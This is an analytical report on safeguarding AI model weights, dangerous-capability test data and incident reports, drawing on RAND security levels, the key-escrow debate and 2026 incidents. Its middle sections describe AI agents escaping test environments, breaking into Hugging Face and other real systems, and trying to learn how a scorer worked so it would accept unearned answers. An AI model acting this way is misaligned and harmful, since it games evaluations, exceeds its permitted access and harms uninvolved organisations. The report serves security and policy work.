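Stolen weights give a thief the results of a training run without the expense. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a model costs far less. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so a thief with $1 million could have generated about 150 billion words. (RAND also gives the cost as $0.0065 per word, but by its own conversion that is roughly the cost of a thousand words.) The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to infer from them.

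An attacker needs only one complete copy of the weights to steal a model. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways attackers reach sensitive data, and recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. Depositing a copy with a custodian goes against that advice unless the custodian is at least as secure as the developer.

A developer's working copies usually have to be on connected computers because customers reach the model over the internet, but an escrow copy can stay offline. Suppose a developer's own copy has a 10% chance of being stolen each year. Adding an offline escrow copy with a 1% annual chance would raise the total chance of theft to 10.9%. Adding a connected government copy as exposed as the developer's would raise it to 19% if the government kept the copy all year, but only to about 10.8% if it kept the copy for 30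 days. A shorter period helps less if an intruder is already inside the government's network.

The size of the weights makes them somewhat easier to protect. Users mostly receive text, which takes up little space, so a custodian can limit how fast data leaves the building without necessarily obstructing users. A thief would need 23 days to remove two terabytes at one megabyte a second, but less than six hours at 100 megabytes a second.

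Such a limit works only if someone notices the theft in time. The OPM intruders went undetected for 286 days after they started on the clearance files, long enough to remove about 25 terabytes at the slower rate. Some experts RAND consulted considered such limits incredibly useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

The newest model is usually worth most to a thief, so adding a developer's older models to the same store raises its value by less. If each generation is worth half as much as the next, five together are worth less than twice as much as the newest alone. Similar models from different developers may also add little for a criminal who needs only one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding copies of them serves no purpose, and even the publication of a similar model leaves a thief with less to gain. An escrow that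 accepted only models a year or two old would therefore be a much less attractive target than a government review of unreleased ones.

### RAND's security levels

The security a custodian needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and capabilities, and defined a security level to match each class. RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each was for each class.

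| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
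| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

If each independent layer stopped only half of the attacks that reached it, 25% of attacks would get through the two layers at SL3, 6% through the four at SL4 and 0.4% through the eight at SL5.

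In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, which would be hard to reconcile with review by several government offices.

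These judgements don't establish how secure any developer is in 2026. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but those documents describe plans for managing risks and are not evidence that the defences work. A developer choosing a custodian needs a recent independent assessment of both its own systems and the custodian's.

Every copy needs the same level of protection. If a developer reaches SL4 and sends its weights to a government site at SL3, a hostile state will find the government site easier to attack. The government site could also be more secure than the developer's. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that given top-secret intelligence, which intelligence agencies already have to provide and a commercial developer may never have needed.

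SL5 conflicts with escrow that lets outside custodians recover the key to a developer's working copy of the weights. It calls for an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any alternative way to retrieve that key. RAND offers its levels as guidance, not as a compliance standard, but cryptographers objected to recoverable keys long before the security of model weights became a concern.

### The argument against key escrow

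In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose master key the government would hold in escrow for release to law enforcement. The government later sought similar access to encryption more widely. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, argued that building in such access would make any encryption system less secure, more expensive and harder to use.

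Escrow creates a new way to get the key to an encrypted message, because the escrow agent can provide it without the owner's involvement. The government also wanted to obtain keys without telling their owners, so the people most likely to notice a mistaken or fraudulent release would not have known about it.

The agent's staff may abuse their access because of greed, ideology or blackmail. Abelson and colleagues warned that abuse could become official practice, for example if a country's police used recovered keys to help its own companies. A collection of keys is also a more valuable target than any single key. In some designs, one key belonging to the agent would unlock everything it held.

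Splitting each key between agents reduces this last danger, but at least doubles the agents' costs. The agents must also join the pieces quickly. US rules required them to answer a government request within two hours at any time of day, and more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies might send one. In that time, an agent would have to verify the officer and the court order, recover the key and send it securely. Abelson and colleagues expected the rush to let forged requests through. They also pointed out that the system for joining the pieces and the complete key it produced would be new targets for attackers.

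The dispute returned in 2015, after the FBI's director and Britain's prime minister called for access to encrypted communications. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) concluded that the potential damage had grown because society relied far more on digital networks. Some systems for official access had also already failed. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping interface in a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. The US National Security Agency found security problems in every switch submitted to it for testing that was built to allow official wiretaps.

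### How far the argument applies to weights

Much of the case against key escrow depends on the speed, secrecy and scale that law enforcement demanded, none of which weights escrow needs. A custodian might hold a few dozen models, compared with the hundreds of billions of recoverable keys projected in the 1997 paper. An inquiry into an accident could often wait two weeks while the custodians met in person and checked the request. The developer could attend whenever the custodians opened the deposit, and object if necessary.

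The 2015 paper supports this distinction. It explains that security engineers would normally keep extremely valuable credentials offline or split them among several holders, but that the demand for rapid access made both impractical. A weights escrow can be kept offline and split among custodians if they rarely open it. If each opening carried a 0.5% chance of theft, the annual chance would be 1% with two openings a year and 23% with weekly openings. An escrow that also served as a testing service would therefore lose most of the benefit of being offline.

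A government custodian could still pass a foreign developer's weights to its own companies or intelligence agencies. Abelson and colleagues asked in 2015 whether the United States and China could accept a single escrow agent, and whether both would have to agree to each request. Those questions are just as difficult for weights. If each government held a share needed to open the deposit, neither could open it alone, but either could block an inspection.

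The 1997 paper also warned that an agent might relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor. A developer's escrow contract should therefore prevent a rival from obtaining the weights by buying the custodian.

Abelson and colleagues favoured systems that destroy each key after use, so that a later intruder cannot steal it. A developer can likewise end the risk of theft by deleting a retired model's weights, whereas escrow prolongs it. An escrow agreement should have an end date, after which the custodians destroy the deposit unless an investigation is under way. A theft of weights is also harder to contain than a theft of keys, because a user can protect future messages by replacing a leaked key, but a thief can keep using a stolen model.

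To save space, custodians who want to divide a deposit would split the encryption key rather than the weights. Under Shamir's method, five shares of two terabytes of weights would take up ten terabytes, and three custodians would have to combine six terabytes to restore the model. Five shares of a typical 32-byte key would take up 160 bytes.

The custodians can then keep the encrypted weights offline in a separate vault. If the vault has an independent 10% chance of a breach in a year, a thief with a 0.86% chance of collecting three of the five shares has a 0.086% chance of getting a readable copy. Adding the developer's own 10% risk brings the total to about 10.1%. But the vault stops helping once the encrypted file has leaked, and encrypting the weights again under a new key doesn't protect the stolen copy.

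The custodians also need to know that the deposit is genuine. Encrypted weights look like random numbers, so a developer could deposit random numbers and nobody would discover it until someone needed the model. To prevent this, an inspector can watch the developer load the weights, repeat some recorded tests and encrypt the same file. The custodians then record a fingerprint of the encrypted file, which lets them check every year that the file hasn't changed, without decrypting it. They can test their shares of the key on a small dummy file, in a room that doesn't contain the weights.

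An offline vault won't have the chips to run a frontier model, so inspecting a deposited model means moving its weights to a data centre. If the developer still exists, its own data centre may be the best choice, since it already holds the weights and using it creates no new target. Otherwise the custodians will need a cloud company or a government laboratory with suitable machines. They should choose that site and test its security before they accept the first deposit, because the weights will be most exposed while the model is running there.

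## Dangerous-capability tests and their results

An overseer who never holds a model's weights may still collect many records of what testers asked the model, what it produced and where its safeguards failed. A thief would use each kind of record differently, and some lose their value within weeks while others keep it for decades. A custodian should therefore decide separately how to store the questions, answer keys, transcripts and scores, though proposals often treat them as one kind of material and would keep them in one store.

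### What a thief gains from each kind of data

A developer that hopes to release a model wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and stolen questions let it train the model to get one. Suppose a regulator restricts any model that answers more than half of a set of biology questions, and a new model can answer 60%. If the developer gets half the questions in advance and trains the model to refuse them, the score drops to 30%. The model passes, though it is as dangerous as before on everything outside the test. Stolen questions stop being useful for cheating when their owner replaces them, or when models can answer nearly all of them and testers switch to a harder test.

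A leaked answer key usually raises the score. A model that can solve 30% of the problems on a test, and has learned the answers to half the test, will score 65%. A regulator might then restrict a model whose real ability doesn't warrant it. Nobody can tell which answers the model worked out and which it learned from the key, so the leak ruins the test for every developer whose model may have been trained on the key.

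Answers to a cybersecurity test can be usable attacks. According to Willison (2026), researchers at four institutions, including UC Berkeley, designed the ExploitGym benchmark to test whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the benchmark has 898 problems built from real flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel. A working attack stays useful to criminals until the owners of the affected machines install the fix, which can take years. The grading program needs the same protection as the answer key, since anyone who understands how it works may be able to fool it without solving the problems.

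A leaked transcript of a model's answers in a biology test may help someone do harm if the answers were correct, and correct advice about a pathogen doesn't go out of date. But most transcripts contain refusals, mistakes or textbook facts, and a thief without training can't easily tell which ones contain correct and dangerous advice without the graders' marks. Suppose 50 transcripts out of 10,000 contain such advice, and an expert needs half an hour to check each transcript. Finding the 50 would take up to 5,000 hours without the marks and 25 hours with them. A custodian should therefore store the marks separately from the transcripts.

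Scores that show which safeguards fail are the quickest to exploit. Suppose one model refuses 99% of requests on a dangerous subject and another refuses 70%. If the attempts are independent, a criminal who makes the same request five times has a 5% chance of getting an answer from the first model and an 83% chance from the second. The scores go out of date when the developer repairs the safeguard, perhaps within weeks. If the model's weights are public, the scores never go out of date, because people can keep running the old version.

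How much a store is worth to a thief depends heavily on how fast its material loses value. Suppose a custodian receives a batch of safeguard scores and a batch of transcripts every month, and each new batch is worth 1. If scores lose half their value every two months, the stored scores will never be worth more than about 3.4 in total. If transcripts lose half their value every ten years, the stored transcripts will be worth about 51 after five years. Deleting each batch of transcripts after a year would keep that total below 12. These rates are guesses, but the gap between them is wide enough that a deletion rule matters far more for transcripts than for scores.

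Pooling also adds more to the value of scores than to the value of transcripts. A thief can compare the scores to choose the weakest model, but the transcripts may repeat the same correct answer.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for many organisations, some of which keep private test material there. It was therefore a shared store of evaluation data before the events of July 2026, although nobody had designed it as one.

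That month OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. It had switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. Agents running on the two models got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and reached its production systems between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's August technical report. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to an analysis by the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

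The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the names and files of all five suggest a connection to the challenges and solutions of ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that these five datasets were only the customer content. The agents also got into an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a few code repositories, and they gained permission to make changes. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from one user's account. They also took a smaller archive of private CyberGym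 test material and put an encrypted copy in a public dataset, where it stayed for a time.

Early accounts of the theft were too definite. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models took test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that network restrictions kept the models out of the main production database and that the five datasets were in a separate internal one. On July 30 Hugging Face also withdrew its stronger wording about answer keys and wrote only of an apparent connection. Nobody has publicly confirmed that all five datasets contained genuine solutions.

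The two companies took a week to discover that they were investigating the same event. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What Hugging Face knew or did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | | Traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
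| July 5 | | Found that someone had taken control of an internal service and shut it down; resumed cyber tests two days later |
| July 13 | Cut off the intruder | Did not know its agents were involved |
| July 16 | Announced an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose | |
| July 17 | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | | Received an alert about its own systems but saw no link to Hugging Face |
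| July 20 | Heard from OpenAI and confirmed that the evidence matched | Found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left, and made the connection |
| July 21 | | Acknowledged responsibility in public |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hugging Face expelled the intruder about two and a half days after the first entry, compared with nearly a year at OPM. Even so, the intruder spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day. A store of test data needs the same alerts, because a model under test keeps working at night and on weekends.

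Sources disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI and Hugging Face both described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR and Redwood Research, who examined about 1,300 agent transcripts from July 7 to 13, concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce an answer to any problem. According to Forlini, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not earned. METR and Redwood's account is probably the better one, because they had access to the agents' written reasoning and Hugging Face did not. If so, test developers should guard the scoring program at least as closely as the answers.

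### What the intrusion implies for pooled test data

One break-in exposed material connected with two benchmarks, a small-scale example of aggregation risk. The agents picked their target by guessing where such material would be. A store widely known to hold every developer's tests would be even easier to guess.

But the agents targeted one particular test, and they would probably have searched for it wherever it seemed likely to be stored. A university server might have been breached sooner than Hugging Face was, and its owners might never have noticed. The case is therefore weak evidence that separate custody would have been safer. Offline storage would have been safer than either, and it suits answer keys well because people need them only for marking.

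The loss was also much smaller than the agents' level of access would suggest. They had administrator-level control of parts of the system, yet Hugging Face found no sign that they had touched unrelated models or datasets. A spy with the same access would have had reasons to take more. Some customers' data was spared partly because the agents had a narrow aim and partly because access to the main database was restricted, but a custodian can count only on the restrictions when planning.

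The AI models taking a test may attack the store that holds its answers, a threat that the earlier economic models leave out. The number of these attackers grows with the number of users, regardless of the material's black-market price. If, for illustration, each round of testing had a 1% chance of producing a serious attempt on the answers, a store that served 20 rounds a year would face an 18% chance of at least one attempt that year. The single incident with the prototype doesn't show how often to expect another, because OpenAI had trained that model to be unusually persistent and had removed safeguards that it uses in its products.

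### Evaluators and suppliers that serve several developers

A developer that refuses to deposit material in a shared store may still give the same material to a testing firm that also works for its rivals. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, had problems with at least three clients in the summer of 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that a mistake in Irregular's test environment had given OpenAI's models internet access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share a name with a real website, and a model broke into the real website.

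The Muse Spark 1.1 incident, which Meta disclosed in early August, also happened in Irregular's test environment. An Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The developers had separate models and contracts, but one faulty setup affected them all, which made this a common-mode failure in containment. None of the three companies reported that anyone had stolen questions or results from Irregular.

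Using the same evaluator also helped expose the fault. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Once Irregular understood the fault, it could check every client's tests for it and correct it once. Five separate testing firms would have been less likely to all make the same mistake, but slower to learn from one another.

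A developer may have to answer for an evaluator's mistakes. On August 7 the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter asking Meta's chief executive whether Meta's own safeguards, containment and monitoring were adequate. A developer that expects such questions should ask for the right to inspect an evaluator's systems before sending it anything.

Clients of a shared evaluator can also affect each other directly. In the July tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, according to OpenAI. An evaluator can reduce this risk by cancelling access tokens after each run and checking what the models left on outside services.

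Suppliers of training data hold similar material, often with less scrutiny. Mercor recruits experts in subjects such as medicine and law to help improve AI models, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed a major breach in spring 2026. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, software that many other companies use, so Mercor's customers were relying on the security of a product they may never have examined.

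The contractors who did the work suffered the clearest harm. They have filed at least seven class actions over the exposure of biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The screenshots could also matter to developers, because they may show the tasks the experts were working on. A custodian that takes screenshots of its staff's computers creates a second, less obvious copy of whatever they handle.

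In April it was still unconfirmed whether the thieves had taken any developer's datasets. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI was investigating but had not paused its projects with Mercor, that Google was assessing the extent of the breach, and that Anthropic had not commented publicly. The same article argues that a rival can reproduce a dataset more easily than the method behind it. If so, the instructions that tell experts how to write and judge answers may be worth more to a thief than the answers. The agents at Hugging Face were seeking something similar when they searched for the scorer.

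The Mercor case is weaker evidence about dangerous-capability tests than the Irregular case, because Mercor's business is training data. But the same experts could also write test questions, and a supplier that writes biology questions for a developer holds part of that developer's test. The developer can limit the damage from a leak by dividing the order among several suppliers, keeping its name off the project and requiring each supplier to delete the questions once they are delivered.

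### Secret questions and marked copies

Test authors can publish some questions so that outsiders can judge the test's quality, and keep others of the same difficulty private. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets then reveals cheating. If a model answers 80% of 200 public questions correctly but only 60% of 200 private ones, the gap is more than four times its standard error of 4.5 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. A model trained to fail the public questions would score higher on the private ones.

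Even one use makes private questions less private, because the developer's computers have to process them. The developer can promise not to keep a record, or run the test on protected hardware, subject to the weaknesses already described. Otherwise, the author has to treat each question as usable only once. If five developers each tested four models a year on 200 new questions per model, they would use up 4,000 questions a year, and few organisations could pay experts to write that many good ones.

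Giving each developer different questions also makes the results harder to compare. Suppose two models are each given a different set of 200 questions and answer about half correctly. A gap of less than about 10 points between their scores could easily be chance. If both models were given the same questions, and their results on each question had a correlation of 0.6, a gap of about 6 points would already be unlikely to be chance. Matching that precision with separate sets would take 500 questions per model.

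One compromise is to test every developer's latest model on the same secret questions in the same week, then retire those questions. Four rounds a year would need 800 questions instead of 4,000 and would keep the results comparable. But developers release models on different schedules, so some would have to delay a release or accept a test of a model they were about to replace.

Marks in the files can reveal a leak after it happens. The simplest mark is a long random string in every test document. A developer that wants to avoid the test can search its training data for the string and remove any documents that contain it. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on a marked file. The method works only against carelessness, because a thief can delete the string in seconds.

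Marks in the wording are harder to remove and can identify the source of a leak. Suppose a tester sends a test to five partners, and 20 of its questions each have two equally good wordings. For each partner's copy, the tester chooses between the wordings at random. If a quarter of the test appears online, it will include about five of the marked questions, and there is a 12% chance that at least one innocent partner's copy will match the leak as well as the guilty partner's. With 40 marked questions, about ten would appear and the chance would fall to 0.4%.

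Two partners can compare their copies, find the differences and mix them, and a thief can destroy the marks by rewriting every question. Marks that survive show whose copy leaked but not who took it. The partner may have been a victim of theft, like the Danish company whose access the intruders used. Marks are therefore most useful for helping testers identify which results to stop trusting. They do not limit the harm from a leaked biology transcript, because a reader can use it whether or not it is marked.

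### Tests at the developer

A developer can also run the test on its own computers and report the result, which avoids creating another store of sensitive material that could be stolen. OpenAI ran ExploitGym this way, without the involvement of the benchmark's creators. The agents still got out of the test environment, so a developer that tests dangerous abilities needs containment as strong as any outside evaluator's.

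In-house tests are also hard to compare. ExploitGym comes with standard instructions for the model, but each developer may change them, and OpenAI did not publish the ones it used, as Forlini notes. A model that gets more time, more computing power or a more helpful prompt will score higher. An overseer who receives two developers' scores without these details may be comparing the test conditions instead of the models. The overseer could require standard settings and send someone to watch, but the developer would still see every question.

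### Evaluators who read evidence on site

Evaluators can instead go to the developer, read confidential material there and publish their conclusions. METR did this at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Developers track this ability because it could make later models arrive faster than anyone can check them. From August 12 to October 29, METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in its analysis.

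This takes little work compared with building a secure store. Doing it at five developers once a year would take about three people working full-time. They would need high-level access and the skill to know what to ask for, and few people have both.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The public saw this conclusion but much less of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and the report acknowledges that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't check it.

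METR had negotiated some protection against misleading redactions. It could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust. But they can't test METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence, much of which METR warns had more than one plausible reading.

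A related review suggests how on-site access can help. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of that time were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer with only the public version could not have made that judgement with the same confidence.

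Comparability across developers suffered more. On Anthropic's own index of model abilities, METR found that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Equal access to the other developers would help decide between these explanations, but a visit to one company can't provide that access.

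Earlier in the year, METR had tried a broader arrangement, assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each company, and each could approve which confidential evidence METR made public but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Redactions weakened the findings less than at Anthropic in the autumn. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing else it left out was important to its conclusions. The two assessments asked different questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that companies are more open when an evaluator assesses several at once.

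Using one evaluator for four developers makes their results easier to compare, but it gives the evaluator four companies' secrets. A thief who stole the evaluator's drafts, interview notes and private reports could learn which company has the weakest controls, even if every original document stays on the developers' premises. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can write its notes on each developer's machines, leave them there and take away only the text that the developer has cleared. The developer can also keep the confidential evidence and give the evaluator its cryptographic fingerprint, so that investigators can confirm two years later that they are reading the same documents. The evaluator's staff will still remember what they read, and developers may reasonably ask them not to join a competitor for a time.

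## Incident and vulnerability reports

An evaluator who visits one developer can judge that developer's evidence but can't tell whether the same problems have occurred elsewhere. Finding out requires comparing reports from several developers, so incident reports gain more from pooling than weights or test results do. But some reports describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and a thief can exploit those flaws within days.

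### What pooled reports reveal, and to whom

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's history of aviation reporting, United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. After the crash, the US government created a reporting system open to every airline's crews.

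As a rough illustration, suppose a hidden fault causes an odd failure at random, on average 0.6 times a year at each of five AI developers, and engineers dismiss such failures until they have seen three. The chance that any of the five sees three in a year is 11%. A custodian that receives all five developers' reports has a 58% chance of seeing three. It will also receive more unrelated failures that happen to look alike, so it may wait for a fourth case before raising an alarm. Its chance of seeing four is 35%, still about three times the 11% chance without pooling.

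The same match helps an attacker. A thief with one developer's report knows one way past one model's safeguards and has to try it on other models to see if it works there, and failed attempts may set off an alarm. But if the thief steals analysts' notes showing which four developers reported the same weakness and which two have fixed it, the thief knows which two models to attack. The notes can therefore be more dangerous than any of the reports they draw on, and they need the strongest protection in the store.

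### Public databases

Two well-known collections of AI incidents are free to read, so a thief would gain at most some unpublished drafts and contact details. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a case for editors to review. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents, including the lawsuits against Mercor, in news from around the world.

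Tampering is a bigger worry, because researchers and officials count the entries. If a database lists 40 incidents for one developer and 25 for its rival, 20 invented reports about the rival would make it look worse. A dishonest competitor could add them without breaking in, by submitting plausible cases or publishing fake news stories for the software to collect. Editors can ask for evidence from more than one source. They can also deposit dated copies and fingerprints of the database elsewhere, which would let outsiders detect later changes but not reports that were false from the start.

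News reports also omit whatever companies don't disclose. Legislators have tried to fill that gap with confidential reports, which, unlike news reports, need protection from theft.

### Who must report AI incidents, and when

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

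New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has a much shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours, and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The deadline drops to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

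Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for these reports. The code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show that it complies with the duty in another way.

| Rule | Type of incident | Recipient | Deadline |
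|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Any critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if the risk is imminent |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days |
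| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | AI Office | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | AI Office | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Office | 15 days |

These deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
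- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A foreign intelligence service could steal a developer's weights and use them quietly for years without triggering the first of these. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen the law after the attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches looks wide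 enough to include such an attack.

A narrow definition of a reportable incident keeps the store small, which limits what a thief could steal. It also makes patterns harder for the custodian to detect, because they usually appear in minor failures and near misses long before anyone dies. The EU code partly corrects this by calling for providers' incident reports to include patterns of near misses that seem connected to the incident.

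### How the laws protect the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so journalists and competitors can't use that law to obtain them. Cal OES must also protect reports "related to internal use" of models (use inside the company) from unauthorised access and limit them to staff who need to know. Read literally, this duty doesn't cover reports of incidents involving models already on sale, though Cal OES is free to protect every report in the same way.

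The law also lets Cal OES or the state's attorney general send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but nothing requires the recipients to protect the reports as well as Cal OES does. The statute sets no date for deleting a report, whereas Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Article 78 also requires them to request only the data they strictly need and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures.

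California receives both kinds of confidential submission, incident reports and summaries of developers' risk assessments, through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Members of the public can use it too, which lets them report failures that the developer missed but also lets them submit false reports. Cal OES must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's.

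One serious incident could soon require reports to California, New York, Illinois and Brussels. Each recipient would then hold a copy, which amounts to unplanned replicated custody. If each had an independent 10% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one leaked the report would be 34%. Legislators have left a way to reduce the copies. Cal OES can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, and New York's new office can do the same, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A single federal recipient would remove the extra copies but would be a more valuable target than any state office.

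### The dispute over Europe's exploited flaws

Governments had this argument earlier over ordinary software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The draft law would have made them tell government agencies within 24 hours, usually before a fix existed. Civil-society organisations objected to this in EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), fearing that dozens of agencies would end up with live databases of unfixed flaws.

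In October, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro, joined by the digital-rights group EFF, made the case in more detail. Their letter, which the think tank R Street published as *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), argued that the database would tempt attackers and that governments might use the flaws for spying. Leaving out technical detail would not solve the problem, because a skilled person who knows that a flaw exists can often find it. The experts also expected researchers to report fewer flaws to manufacturers if every report led to many government notifications.

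They had good reason to doubt that governments can keep such secrets. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

However, criminals already know about the flaws that the law covers, and national response teams can often limit the damage before a patch exists, for instance by telling hospitals to disconnect a device. The experts thought the agencies would not be able to do much with the information. If they were right, the list brings risk and no benefit, but if the agencies can act on it, a day's warning may prevent more harm than the list creates. How much the agencies can do probably varies by country.

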